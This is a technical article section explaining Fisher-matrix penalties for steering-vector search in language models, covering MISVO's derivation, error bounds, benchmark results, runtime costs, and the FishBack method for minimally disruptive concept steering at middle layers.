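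Here the prefix $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the token-level KL after that prefix. The prefixes have to come from the steered model because it is the first argument of the divergence. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) makes the same point about training objectives, where the KL direction also determines which model generates the prefixes.

A steering vector therefore affects the sequence-level KL by changing both the token probabilities at its own position and which text is likely to precede later positions. Suppose the first word is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. After "yes", "thanks" and "sorry" are equally likely. After "no", "thanks" has probability 1% and "sorry" 99%. If a vector at the second position raises the logit of "thanks" by 1, the KL at that position is 0.111 nats after "yes" and 0.010 nats after "no".

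Without steering at the first position, the sequence-level KL is the average of these KL values, about 0.060. Raising the logit of "yes" by a small $\varepsilon$ raises its probability by $\varepsilon/4$, which increases the expected KL at the second position by about $0.025\,\varepsilon$. The KL at the first position is still zero to first order. A search that followed the full KL gradient would therefore steer the first word slightly towards "no", only because the second vector does less damage after "no".

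Entesari and colleagues separate these effects exactly in their Theorem 1:

$$\nabla_{u_t}\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi_u}\big[F_t(u_t)\big]\,u_t \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}\big[\ell_{>t}\,s_t\big]$$

In the first term, $F_t(u_t)$ is the Fisher matrix computed from the steered probabilities instead of the reference ones. For a fixed prefix, $F_t(u_t)\,u_t$ is the exact gradient of the token-level KL, even when $u_t$ is large. The approximation error comes from holding the matrix at its value for $u_t = 0$.

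The second term accounts for the change in later prefixes. Here $\ell_{>t}$ is the log-ratio between steered and reference probabilities, summed over all tokens after position $t$, and $s_t$ is the gradient of the current token's log-probability with respect to $u_t$, which is the direction that makes that token more likely. The term therefore pushes the divergence gradient towards tokens whose continuations have high log-ratios and away from tokens whose continuations have low ones. It has this simple form because vectors added just before the output head affect later positions only through the generated text.

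Estimating the second term requires sampling responses from the steered model. Each sample contributes a sum of log-ratios over perhaps hundreds of later tokens, so the estimate can be very noisy. Entesari and colleagues therefore leave this term out of the penalty.

The same issue arises when researchers train a model's parameters with a KL penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a popular implementation that adds up the gradients of the token-level KLs and so misses the current token's effect on later tokens. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the sequence-level gradient weights each token by the log-ratios from that token onwards, while the token-level gradient uses only the token's own log-ratio.

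### Three versions of the Fisher matrix

Even without the second term, a search has to decide which model writes the prefixes and which model supplies the token probabilities. Entesari and colleagues define three versions of the matrix:

| Matrix | Prefixes written by | Token probabilities from | Changes during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde F_t^u$ | steered model | steered model | yes |
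| $\bar F_t^u$ | steered model | reference model | yes |
| $\bar F_t$ | reference model | reference model | no |

The matrix $\tilde F_t^u$ gives the first term of Theorem 1 exactly. MISVO instead uses $\bar F_t$, the only one that stays fixed, so its complete penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t$$

This is the quadratic approximation of the reference-prefix KL. It also approximates the sequence-level KL for small steering vectors, because the steered and reference models then generate nearly the same prefixes.

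MISVO starts with all steering vectors at zero, so its first K rollouts are ordinary responses from the reference model. Averaging the Fisher matrices at position $t$ over these rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of $\bar F_t$ without extra sampling. But, as with AISP's vectors, the same position can have very different contexts in different rollouts, and the average combines them all. If steering then turns a short refusal into a long explanation, the stored matrix is based on contexts that no longer occur in the steered model's responses.

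A compression experiment by Xu gives some indirect evidence that an average Fisher matrix can still be useful. Xu removed directions from the output head according to their expected Fisher cost, computed once on a set of calibration texts. In all ten models, removing 10% or 20% of the directions this way increased the loss on other texts less than removing random directions did. Removing the directions that the head amplifies least increased it more. But compression doesn't change the text in response to a reward, so this experiment can't show how quickly a frozen matrix becomes outdated during steering.

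### What the error bound guarantees

Theorem 2 limits the error from using $\bar F_t u_t$ in place of the full gradient of the sequence-level KL. Let $B$ be the largest factor by which the output head can stretch a vector (its largest singular value), and let $V$ be the vocabulary size. The theorem has three parts:

$$\|\tilde F_t^u - \bar F_t^u\| \le 3B^3\|u_t\|$$

$$\|\bar F_t^u - \bar F_t\| \le \sqrt{V}\,B^3 \sum_{s<t}\|u_s\|$$

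$$\|\text{omitted term}\| \le B^3\sum_{s>t}\|u_s\|^2$$

The first inequality bounds the error from using reference probabilities at position $t$. This error depends only on the vector at $t$, since the prefixes are the same on both sides. The second inequality bounds the change in prefixes. Every earlier vector can alter the text, so the bound adds up their lengths. The last inequality bounds the term for altered later prefixes. That term depends on the KL divergence at later positions, which grows at most with the squared lengths of the later vectors.

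Together they give

$$\|\nabla_{u_t}\mathrm{KL} - \bar F_t u_t\| \le 3B^3\|u_t\|^2 + \sqrt{V}B^3\|u_t\|\sum_{s<t}\|u_s\| + B^3\sum_{s>t}\|u_s\|^2$$

Halving every steering vector halves $\bar F_t u_t$ but reduces this error bound to a quarter. The frozen Fisher gradient therefore agrees with the full KL gradient to first order near zero. This is an advantage over squared length, whose gradient is generally wrong even for very small vectors.

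The guarantee weakens as responses get longer. If every vector has length $r$, the bound grows roughly with $r^2$ times the number of tokens, while $\bar F_t u_t$ grows only with $r$. To keep the same relative guarantee at four times the response length, the vectors must be about a quarter as long. The theorem also limits only the absolute error, so in a direction where $\bar F_t u_t$ is close to zero, even a small error can exceed the whole gradient. Pushes towards rare tokens are often in such directions.

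The constants are very large for real models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports measurements of the output heads of three models that Entesari and colleagues did not use in their experiments. The last two columns show how long the steering vectors can be before the first two inequalities become uninformative. Neither difference can exceed $B^2$, because each matrix has a norm between 0 and $B^2$.

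| Model | Vocabulary size | Largest singular value | Limit for $\|u_t\|$ | Limit for earlier lengths combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 21.76 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 135.43 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 409.66 | 0.0008 | 0.000005 |

In Entesari and colleagues' experiments, the combined steering vectors reached lengths in the hundreds, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that scale.

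Part of this looseness comes from the proof, such as the unnecessary factor $\sqrt{V}$. Pinsker's inequality limits the total change in probabilities to $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and the token-level KL is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wu\|^2$. Together, these give the second inequality with $B^3$ instead of $\sqrt{V}B^3$. For GPT-OSS-120B, this raises the limit on the earlier vectors' combined length from 0.0001 to 0.046, which is still tiny. The constant $B$ may also include a shift shared by all logits, which has no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the average row from $W$ would remove that shift without changing the Fisher matrix.

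The actual error may be much smaller than these worst-case limits, since most vectors don't point in the direction that the head stretches most. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the approximation is good enough at realistic lengths. Entesari and colleagues also note that the theorem does not control how errors accumulate over many updates. A search that follows a slightly wrong gradient at each step can still end up far from the reference model.

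### Computing the penalty without building the matrix

The gradient of the penalty at position $t$ is $\bar F_t u_t$, so the search only needs the product of the Fisher matrix with a vector. Entesari and colleagues compute it without constructing the matrix. For a single prefix, with $v = Wu$,

$$Fu = W^\top\big(p \odot v - p\,(p^\top v)\big)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The calculation first finds the logit changes $v$, then subtracts their average $p^\top v$ from each one and multiplies the results by the token probabilities. Multiplying by $W^\top$ converts the result back into a vector the size of the hidden state.

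For $u = (0,4)$ in the three-token example, the logit changes are (0, 0, 4) and their average is 0.04. Subtracting the average and multiplying by the probabilities gives (−0.036, −0.0036, 0.0396), and the last step gives $Fu = (-0.0036, 0.0396)$. The penalty moves the vector in the direction opposite to $Fu$, which mostly lowers the third token's logit. It also raises the second token's logit slightly, making the logit changes a little more uniform across tokens.

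If the hidden state has $d$ numbers, each product takes on the order of $Vd$ operations, while building the matrix takes on the order of $Vd^2$. For an output head the size of GPT-OSS-120B's, with $V = 201{,}088$ and $d = 2{,}880$, one product takes about 1.2 billion multiplications and building one matrix takes about 1.7 trillion. Storing a matrix for each of 512 positions would require about 4.2 billion numbers.

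Estimating $\bar F_t u_t$ from K reference rollouts means averaging K such products at every position and repeating this at every step. A search that builds the matrices only has to build them once, and each product then takes little computation. But with 16 rollouts and 16 steps at these sizes, the matrix-free calculation still needs about 90 times fewer multiplications in total.

The matrix-free version has to store information about the reference rollouts instead. Storing the pre-logit states for 16 rollouts of 512 tokens takes about 24 million numbers, but the search then has to recompute the token probabilities from them. Storing the probabilities as well avoids recomputing them but takes about 1.6 billion numbers. Since $W$ and $u_t$ are the same for all rollouts, a search with stored probabilities could also average the expressions in brackets first and multiply by $W^\top$ only once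 per position.

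## MISVO: steering with the Fisher penalty

MISVO uses the frozen Fisher penalty in a search for better steering vectors. Like AISP, it keeps one vector per position, adds it to the pre-logit state, and improves the vectors over S steps of K rollouts. But where AISP averages random noise, MISVO estimates a gradient and uses it to climb the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_u}[R(y)] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top \bar F_t\, u_t$$

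Entesari and colleagues estimate the gradient of the first term with REINFORCE, an algorithm that researchers normally use to train a model's parameters.

### One step of the search

All vectors start at zero. In each step, MISVO samples K responses from the steered model and the evaluator scores them. MISVO then compares each reward $R_i$ with the average reward of the other K − 1 responses, $\bar R_i$. If response $i$ has token $y_t^i$ at position $t$, the estimated reward gradient is

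$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R_i)\, W^\top\big(e_{y_t^i} - p_t^i\big)$$

Here $p_t^i$ holds the steered model's token probabilities at that position, and $e_{y_t^i}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token that the model picked and 0 for all others. The update adds this gradient and subtracts the gradient of the penalty:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \eta\,\big(g_t - \lambda \bar F_t u_t\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

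The product $W^\top(e_y - p)$ is the output-head row of the chosen token minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. Moving the hidden state in this direction makes the chosen token more likely. The update therefore makes tokens from responses that scored above the others more likely, and tokens from those that scored below less likely.

MISVO uses only the numerical value of the reward, so a black-box evaluator is enough. Steering changes how often a given response occurs, but not its reward. To calculate the gradient of the expected reward, MISVO therefore only has to differentiate the response's log-probability, which it can do using $W$ and $p$.

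In the three-token example from the previous section, the tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Suppose a response is a single token, and the second token earns a reward of 3 while the other two earn 1. Of four rollouts, three produce the first token and one produces the second. Each of the first three rollouts earns 0.67 less than the average of the other three, and the fourth earns 2 more. The formula gives $g = (0.5, 0)$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the vector becomes (0.05, 0), which raises the second token's probability from 9.0% to 9.4%.

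The exact gradient is about (0.16, 0), a third of this estimate. The estimate was too large because the second token came up once in four draws, when its expected rate is once in eleven. Such errors average out over many steps, but MISVO takes only 16 or 32.

### Why it leaves out a response's own reward

Without the subtraction, if every response to a prompt scored about 9, the gradient would push the vectors towards every sampled token, good or bad. Those pushes cancel on average, but with 16 rollouts they leave a lot of noise. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) proves that subtracting the average of the other rewards does not bias the gradient. The other rollouts are independent of rollout $i$, and $W^\top(e_y - p)$ averages to zero, so the subtracted term also averages to zero.

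If the average included the response's own reward, the estimate would be multiplied by (K − 1)/K. At K = 16, this would make the estimate about 6% smaller and the penalty slightly stronger than the chosen $\lambda$ implies.

*Back to Basics* (2024), which uses the same leave-one-out average to train language models, compares it to a value function that has no parameters and is re-estimated at every step. Unlike RE-Control, MISVO therefore has no value network to train, but the average estimates the expected reward only for the prompt as a whole, not for each position in the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that methods of this kind assign the same credit to every token of a response. If a good answer contains a clumsy phrase, MISVO reinforces that phrase too, until other rollouts correct this.

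AISP has the same difficulty in a worse form because of its many noise values, while the only randomness in MISVO is which tokens the model picked. The size of MISVO's update also depends on how certain the model was. If the model picks a token it gave 99.9% probability, $e_y - p$ is almost zero and the position hardly contributes. MISVO therefore concentrates on uncertain positions to some extent automatically, whereas GGRO needs an entropy threshold to do so.

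### How the penalty acts during the search

MISVO uses the unsteered rollouts from the first step for both the first reward gradient and the estimate of $\bar F_t$, so the Fisher matrix requires no extra samples. Entesari and colleagues count these rollouts towards the sampling budget. The first update doesn't need the matrix, because the penalty's gradient is zero when the vectors are zero.

From the second step on, the penalty shrinks the existing vector by an amount that depends on direction. Along an eigenvector of the Fisher matrix with eigenvalue $\mu$, the update multiplies the vector's component by $1 - \eta\lambda\mu$ before adding the new reward gradient. At the published settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, this removes 10% per step for an eigenvalue of 1, but less than 1% for an eigenvalue of 0.08, as in the example. The penalty therefore does little to stop the vector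 from growing in directions that barely affect the likely tokens.

In the example, with an exact KL penalty at $\lambda = 1$, the best vector raises the second token's logit by 2 and its probability to 42%, which matches the ideal distribution $q^*$. With the frozen Fisher penalty, reward and penalty balance only at a logit change of about 3.8, where the token has a probability of 81%, because the quadratic underestimates the KL divergence caused by a push towards a token that was rare at the start. But fifteen updates along the exact gradient would raise the logit by less than 0.75, so the number of steps and the learning rate limit the steering as well as $\lambda$ does.

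After the last step, MISVO returns the response with the highest reward from the whole search, along with the final vectors. Since the first batch is unsteered, the returned response never scores lower than the best of K ordinary samples. Bad steering in later steps wastes part of the budget but can't lower the reported reward.

MISVO also handles tied rewards well. If all K programs in a batch fail every unit test, the differences $R_i - \bar R_i$ are zero and so is the reward gradient. At the start of a search, the vectors stay at zero and the next batch is another set of ordinary samples, so MISVO behaves exactly like Best-of-N until one program does better than another. Later in the search, a tie leaves only the penalty, which moves the vectors back towards zero. In AISP, by contrast, a tie adds averaged noise to the vectors.

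### The experiments

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with Best-of-N and AISP on two tasks. For SHP, the collection of Reddit questions, they used 500 prompts and a Skywork reward model. For MBPP+, they used 120 short Python problems, and the reward was the share of unit tests passed. They ran both tasks on Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B, Google's Gemma3-4B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, and only SHP on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, for a total of seven combinations of model and task.

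Every method generated 256 responses per prompt with the two smaller models (16 steps of 16 rollouts) and 1,024 with the two larger ones (32 steps of 32). The main measure was the best reward among each prompt's responses, averaged over prompts. Entesari and colleagues ran each comparison with three random seeds.

Best-of-N used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw. This usually makes individual responses better but less varied. The published MISVO algorithm samples from the full steered distribution, so part of any difference between the methods could come from the sampling rule. Running Best-of-N without top-p truncation would separate the effect of the sampling rule from the effect of the method.

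The MISVO experiments used $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$ for all models and both tasks, although the two rewards have very different scales. Skywork scores differ by several points from one response to another, while the share of tests passed runs only from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the ideal distribution for MBPP+ multiplies the odds of a perfect program against one that fails every test by only $e \approx 2.7$. If a model writes a perfect program 10% of the time and one that fails every test otherwise, the ideal distribution raises the 10% to only 23%. Small reward differences also produce small gradients. The programming results therefore come from fairly gentle steering, and a lower $\lambda$ with a higher learning rate might do better or worse.

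### Rewards against Best-of-N and AISP

On SHP, MISVO scored higher than both other methods on three of the four models. On Llama-3-8B it beat Best-of-N but lost to AISP.

In a separate comparison on 100 SHP prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, MISVO had an average reward of 9.60, compared with 9.28 for AISP and 8.89 for Best-of-N. MISVO's rewards had a standard deviation of 3.4 across prompts, so each average is uncertain by about 0.3, as much as MISVO's lead over AISP. Most of that variation probably comes from some prompts being easier than others, which affects all the methods alike. The averages don't show how consistently MISVO beat the other methods on the same prompt.

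In the main SHP run with the same model, the average reward of MISVO's rollouts rose during the search, while AISP's fell in the later steps. The rising average means that the steering vectors made high-scoring responses more common. The best reward so far wouldn't show this, because it can never fall, even in plain sampling.

As Entesari and colleagues acknowledge, the same Skywork model guided the search and scored the winners in the SHP experiment, so the results can't distinguish better answers from answers that the model scores too highly. AISP's gain shrank when a second reward model did the scoring, and MISVO has not been tested this way.

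On MBPP+, the reward is what the user wants, at least as far as the tests cover it. The figures below are percentages of unit tests passed by the best program found, with the standard deviation across the three seeds.

| Model | Samples | Best-of-N | AISP, λ = 0.1 | AISP, λ = 1 | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 256 | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 67.5 ± 1.4 | 66.9 ± 1.7 | 73.9 ± 2.7 |
| Gemma3-4B | 256 | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 74.2 ± 0.8 | 73.3 ± 0.8 | 76.1 ± 2.1 |
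| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 73.3 ± 1.4 | 70.8 ± 2.5 | 70.0 ± 0.8 | 73.3 ± 1.4 |

MISVO beats Best-of-N by 3.6 points on the smallest model, or about four of the 120 problems, and by 2.2 points on Gemma3-4B. The two methods tie on Llama-3-8B. The paper's abstract reports that MISVO has the highest average reward in six of seven settings, but that count includes this tie. MISVO won outright in five settings and lost to AISP in the remaining one.

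Even the two programming wins are uncertain. Judging from the spread between seeds, MISVO leads Best-of-N by about 2.1 standard errors on LFM2.5-1.2B and 1.6 on Gemma3-4B. With only three runs per method, a lead has to exceed about three standard errors before it is unlikely to be due to chance. MISVO came first or joint first on all three models, which makes a real advantage more plausible, but running more seeds would settle the question better than testing more models.

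On the two models where MISVO beat Best-of-N, its results also varied more between seeds. This is to be expected, since the search builds on its early samples. If the first batch happens to include a good program, it can point the vectors in a useful direction. Otherwise, the search stays close to plain sampling.

All of these results come from the researchers who developed MISVO. As of early October 2026, there is no known independent replication.

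### Why the cruder Fisher estimate might do best

The frozen matrix $\bar F_t$ is the least faithful of the three versions in the previous section. Entesari and colleagues tested all three on SHP with LFM2.5-1.2B and also tried penalising the KL divergence directly. They used 500 prompts and a single seed.

| Penalty | Prefixes from | Token probabilities from | Average best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
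| Frozen Fisher, $\bar F_t$ | reference model | reference model | 9.26 |
| Fisher, $\bar F_t^u$ | steered model | reference model | 9.06 |
| Fisher, $\tilde F_t^u$ | steered model | steered model | 8.92 |
| Direct KL | | | 8.35 |

The reward falls as the penalty gets closer to the true KL gradient. The three Fisher versions differ by at most 0.34 in reward, and their order may be accidental because each was run with only one seed. But there are also reasons the frozen matrix could have a real advantage.

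One difference is stability. Every version estimates its matrix from 16 rollouts, so the estimates contain errors. In the frozen version, these errors stay the same throughout, so the search optimizes against one fixed penalty. In the other two versions, the errors change at every step.

The frozen matrix also keeps pulling the vector back once steering has made a token nearly certain. At that point $\tilde F_t^u$, like the exact KL, hardly pulls it back, and the position can stay stuck on one token. The frozen matrix therefore preserves some variety among the rollouts, which helps a search that returns its single best response.

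The settings may also have favoured the frozen version. Entesari and colleagues ran the alternatives with the $\lambda$ and learning rate from their main experiments, where MISVO uses the frozen matrix. A different $\lambda$ might suit the alternatives better.

The gap to the direct KL penalty is larger, at 0.91. In the 100-prompt comparison, the direct-KL version scored 8.49, while Best-of-N scored 8.89, so steering with the theoretically correct penalty did worse than not steering. Entesari and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause, but a likely one is noise in the sums of log-ratios, which here cover up to 512 tokens. If these sums vary by ten between rollouts while the rewards vary by three, chance differences in the log-ratios dominate the update. The direct penalty is less likely to have been too strict, since its vectors disturbed the model more than MISVO's did.

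### Time and memory

Comparing methods at the same number of samples doesn't account for how each one uses the hardware. Entesari and colleagues timed ten SHP prompts, run one after another on a single H200 GPU, with a budget of 256 responses of up to 512 tokens.

| Method | LFM2.5-1.2B: time | LFM2.5-1.2B: peak memory | Gemma3-4B: time | Gemma3-4B: peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 24.4 s | 3.7 GB | 79.1 s | 12.2 GB |
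| AISP | 43.3 s | 3.5 GB | 195.7 s | 10.5 GB |
| MISVO | 49.3 s | 10.7 GB | 167.1 s | 38.8 GB |

MISVO takes about twice as long as Best-of-N and uses three times the memory. Most of the extra time probably comes from working in rounds. Best-of-N generates all 256 responses in one batch, which uses a GPU efficiently, while the steering methods generate 16 at a time and wait for the scores before starting the next round. AISP's updates take almost no time, yet it was 19 seconds slower than Best-of-N on the smaller model. MISVO's gradient and penalty calculations added only six more seconds.

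Most of the memory holds the reference model's hidden states and vectors with one entry per vocabulary token. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, a single set of probabilities for 16 rollouts of 512 tokens has about 2.1 billion entries, or 4.2 GB at two bytes each. Splitting the vocabulary calculations into smaller pieces should reduce peak memory use, but Entesari and colleagues did not test this.

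Best-of-N could draw more than 500 samples, instead of 256, in the time MISVO takes. If the rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, doubling N raises the expected best reward by about 0.2 standard deviations. MISVO would therefore keep its lead of 0.71 on the 100 SHP prompts unless rewards for the same prompt have a standard deviation of more than about three points. The result on MBPP+ is harder to predict, because another 256 programs might well solve some of the roughly four problems that separate the methods. With several GPUs, Best-of-N's time advantage would be even larger.

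Comparing the methods by number of samples is fairer when scoring takes most of the time or money, for instance if each evaluation runs a slow test suite or calls a paid service. Both methods then use 256 evaluations, and MISVO's extra 25 seconds on the small model may hardly matter. For a fast reward model on the same GPU, as in these experiments, elapsed time better reflects the burden on the user.

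Another alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small matrices added to the model and could also be fitted to a single prompt. It can change the computation in ways that a vector added before the output head can't, but it usually needs gradients through the transformer layers. Entesari and colleagues leave this comparison to future work and don't claim that steering is preferable.

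## FishBack: the least disruptive direction at a middle layer

MISVO's Fisher penalty covers only vectors added just before the output head. FishBack, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, extends the Fisher matrix to middle layers. Unlike MISVO, which weighs reward against divergence, FishBack doesn't use a reward. It fixes how much a concept should change, such as the preference for "runs" over "run", and looks for the vector that achieves this with the least effect on other predictions.

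### Carrying the Fisher matrix back

Let $h$ be the hidden state at a middle layer. The remaining layers turn it into the pre-logit state. The Jacobian $J$ of that computation is the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th coordinate of the pre-logit state changes as the $j$-th coordinate of $h$ increases. For GPT-2 Small, $J$ is a $768 \times 768$ matrix. A small steering vector $\delta h$ changes the pre-logit state by about $J\,\delta h$.

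The Fisher matrix at the output head, here written $H$, gives the approximate KL divergence that this change causes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(J\,\delta h)^\top H\,(J\,\delta h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

In the earlier three-token example, the diagonal entries of $H$ are 0.0819 and 0.0099, so moving the second number of the pre-logit state disrupts the output much less than moving the first by the same amount. Suppose the later layers leave the first number unchanged and triple the second. The second diagonal entry of $G$ is then nine times that of $H$, about 0.089, so moving either number at the middle layer disrupts the output roughly equally.

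*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) checked the approximation on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changing hidden states at three depths. For small changes, the measured KL divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.00. Like $H$, the matrix applies to one next-token prediction after a fixed text, so it doesn't cover how altered keys and values affect later tokens.

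$G$ is very uneven across directions. Wang and colleagues measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the disruption. On GPT-2 Small, the median was about 18 of 768 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was only 3 to 6 of 4,096, though they calculated this from an approximation that keeps 50 directions.

### The cheapest way to change a concept

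FishBack represents a concept as a vector $\beta$ at the pre-logit state that points from the base forms of verbs towards the inflected ones. It carries this vector back to the middle layer as $q = J^\top\beta$, the direction in which the concept score rises fastest. To first order, a steering vector $\delta h$ changes the score by $q^\top\delta h$. FishBack sets this change to a chosen amount $\rho$ and minimises the disruption, measured by $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta h^\top G\,\delta h$.

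At the minimum, no small change to the vector that keeps the concept score fixed can lower the cost. The cost's gradient, $G\,\delta h$, must therefore be a multiple of $q$, so $\delta h = \nu\, G^\dagger q$ for some number $\nu$. Here $G^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse except that it ignores directions in which $G$ is zero. The condition $q^\top\delta h = \rho$ determines $\nu$ and gives

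$$\delta h = \frac{\rho\, G^\dagger q}{q^\top G^\dagger q}$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives a step along $q$ itself, the Euclidean direction. For a two-dimensional example, let

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = (2, 1), \qquad \rho = 1$$

Then $G^\dagger q = (2, 10)$ and $q^\top G^\dagger q = 14$, so the best vector is $(2, 10)/14$.

| Direction | Steering vector | Length | Concept change | Quadratic cost |
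|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.40, 0.20) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.082 |
| FishBack | (0.14, 0.71) | 0.73 | 1 | 0.036 |

FishBack's vector is longer than the Euclidean vector but less than half as disruptive, because it mostly changes the second number, where changes cause little disruption. The Euclidean vector mostly changes the first number because the concept score is more sensitive to it.

How much FishBack reduces disruption depends on $q$ as well as $G$. If $a$ and $b$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $G$, the Euclidean vector can be at most $(a+b)^2/(4ab)$ times as disruptive as the best one, or about 3.0 times in this example. If $q$ pointed along just one of the two coordinates, both methods would choose the same vector.

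### From a concept to a reward

The same matrix can guide a reward search. Suppose that, for small steering vectors, the expected reward rises by $g^\top u$, where $g$ is the reward's gradient at the middle layer. The penalised objective is then

$$g^\top u - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,u^\top G u$$

Setting its gradient, $g - \lambda G u$, to zero gives $u = G^\dagger g/\lambda$. This is FishBack's direction with the reward gradient in place of $q$, and the penalty weight now sets the vector's length. With $g = (2,1)$ and $\lambda = 14$, it is exactly the vector in the table. (If part of $g$ lies in a direction that $G$ counts as free, the objective has no maximum, and the pseudoinverse ignores that part.)

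This is a natural-gradient step, which researchers also use to train model parameters. Picozzi derives it for any differentiable objective. $g$ could come from a value network like RE-Control's or from a backward pass through a reward model. For a black-box reward, the search would first have to estimate $g$ from rollouts, as MISVO does.

A natural-gradient step multiplies the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix, whereas MISVO follows the ordinary gradient and uses its Fisher matrix only in the penalty. If $g$ stayed constant, both methods would eventually reach the same vector, but MISVO would approach it very slowly in weakly penalized directions. With the example's matrix in MISVO's penalty, $g = (2,1)$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the best vector is (2, 10), but MISVO reaches only (1.63, 1.49) after 16 updates.

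Rescaling by $G^{-1}$ also magnifies errors in $g$, so an error of 0.1 in its second number becomes an error of 1 in the vector. Such errors are likely because MISVO estimates the gradient from a few dozen rollouts at most. Small eigenvalues can also belong to pushes towards rare tokens, where the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence can be far too low. The usual precaution is damping, which limits how far any direction is stretched by replacing $G^{-1}$ with $(G + \alpha I)^{-1}$.

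Rescaling also provides no stopping point, so without a penalty the search keeps moving away from the reference model until the reward gradient is zero. FishBack stops when the concept reaches its target, but a reward search would need a penalty or a limit on the number of steps. If it used a penalty, it could rescale the penalised gradient, which in this example would cover 81% of the distance to the best vector in both directions after 16 updates.

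### How FishBack works in practice

Wang and colleagues steer in 30 steps. On GPT-2 Small, they recompute $J$ and $G$ exactly at every step. For the 8-billion-parameter models, forming $G$ takes too much computation, so they compute only its products with vectors. Each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. They use 140 products to find the 50 most disruptive directions, and hold $J$ fixed from then on. Recomputing $J$ at each step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results.

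They also modify the closed form. On real models, $G^\dagger q$ can be nearly perpendicular to $q$, so even a very long vector changes the concept little. They therefore keep only the part of the damped solution perpendicular to $q$ and add a fixed amount of $q$, which sets the cosine between the vector and $q$ to 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models. In the two-dimensional example, a cosine of 0.5 gives (0.05, 0.89), with a disruption of 0.041, slightly worse than the optimum but still half the Euclidean value. The experiments thus test a compromise between the optimal direction and $q$.

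### Tests on verb forms

The three concepts are changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "run" to "running" and "run" to "ran". The test texts come from C4, a large collection of web pages. Wang and colleagues kept positions where the three most likely next tokens were all base or inflected verb forms with a combined probability of at least 70%. They steered until the inflected forms made up 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability of all the listed verb forms, and compared methods only at equal concept change.

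Off-target KL measures the damage. It is the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered distributions over the remaining tokens, with each distribution rescaled to sum to one. The table gives the median and interquartile range of each method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, followed by the percentage of cases in which FishBack's was lower. It covers layers 3 to 11 of GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the other models.

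| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of averages) | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 69% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71% |
| ActAdd (difference of two prompts) | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 94% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 85% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85% |
| ITI (attention-head probes) | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), 80% | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), 78% | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), 88% |
| ReFT (trained edits) | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), 87% | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), 71% | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), 70% |
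| Representation Surgery (affine edits) | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), 81% | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), 77% | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), 75% |
| Euclidean ablation | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 87% |
| Best baseline in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 64% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 67% |

FishBack usually does less damage than the baselines, but it does more damage than CAA in about three cases in ten on every model. The last row compares FishBack with whichever of the five baselines did the least damage in each case. This is a demanding comparison, because a user could not know in advance which baseline that would be. FishBack still does less damage about two thirds of the time.

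The Euclidean ablation follows the same procedure but steers along $q$, so it isolates the effect of the matrix. On GPT-2 Small, removing the matrix raises off-target KL by about 30%, which is less than FishBack's lead over any of the five baselines. Some of that lead probably comes from recomputing $q$ for each text and step, which the baselines don't do. The matrix matters more on the larger models.

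The comparison leaves out cases in which either method missed the target, so the ratios describe only cases in which the baselines worked at least moderately well. The baselines missed many targets, reaching between 29% and 68% at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, where FishBack reached 98%. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached only about 70%.

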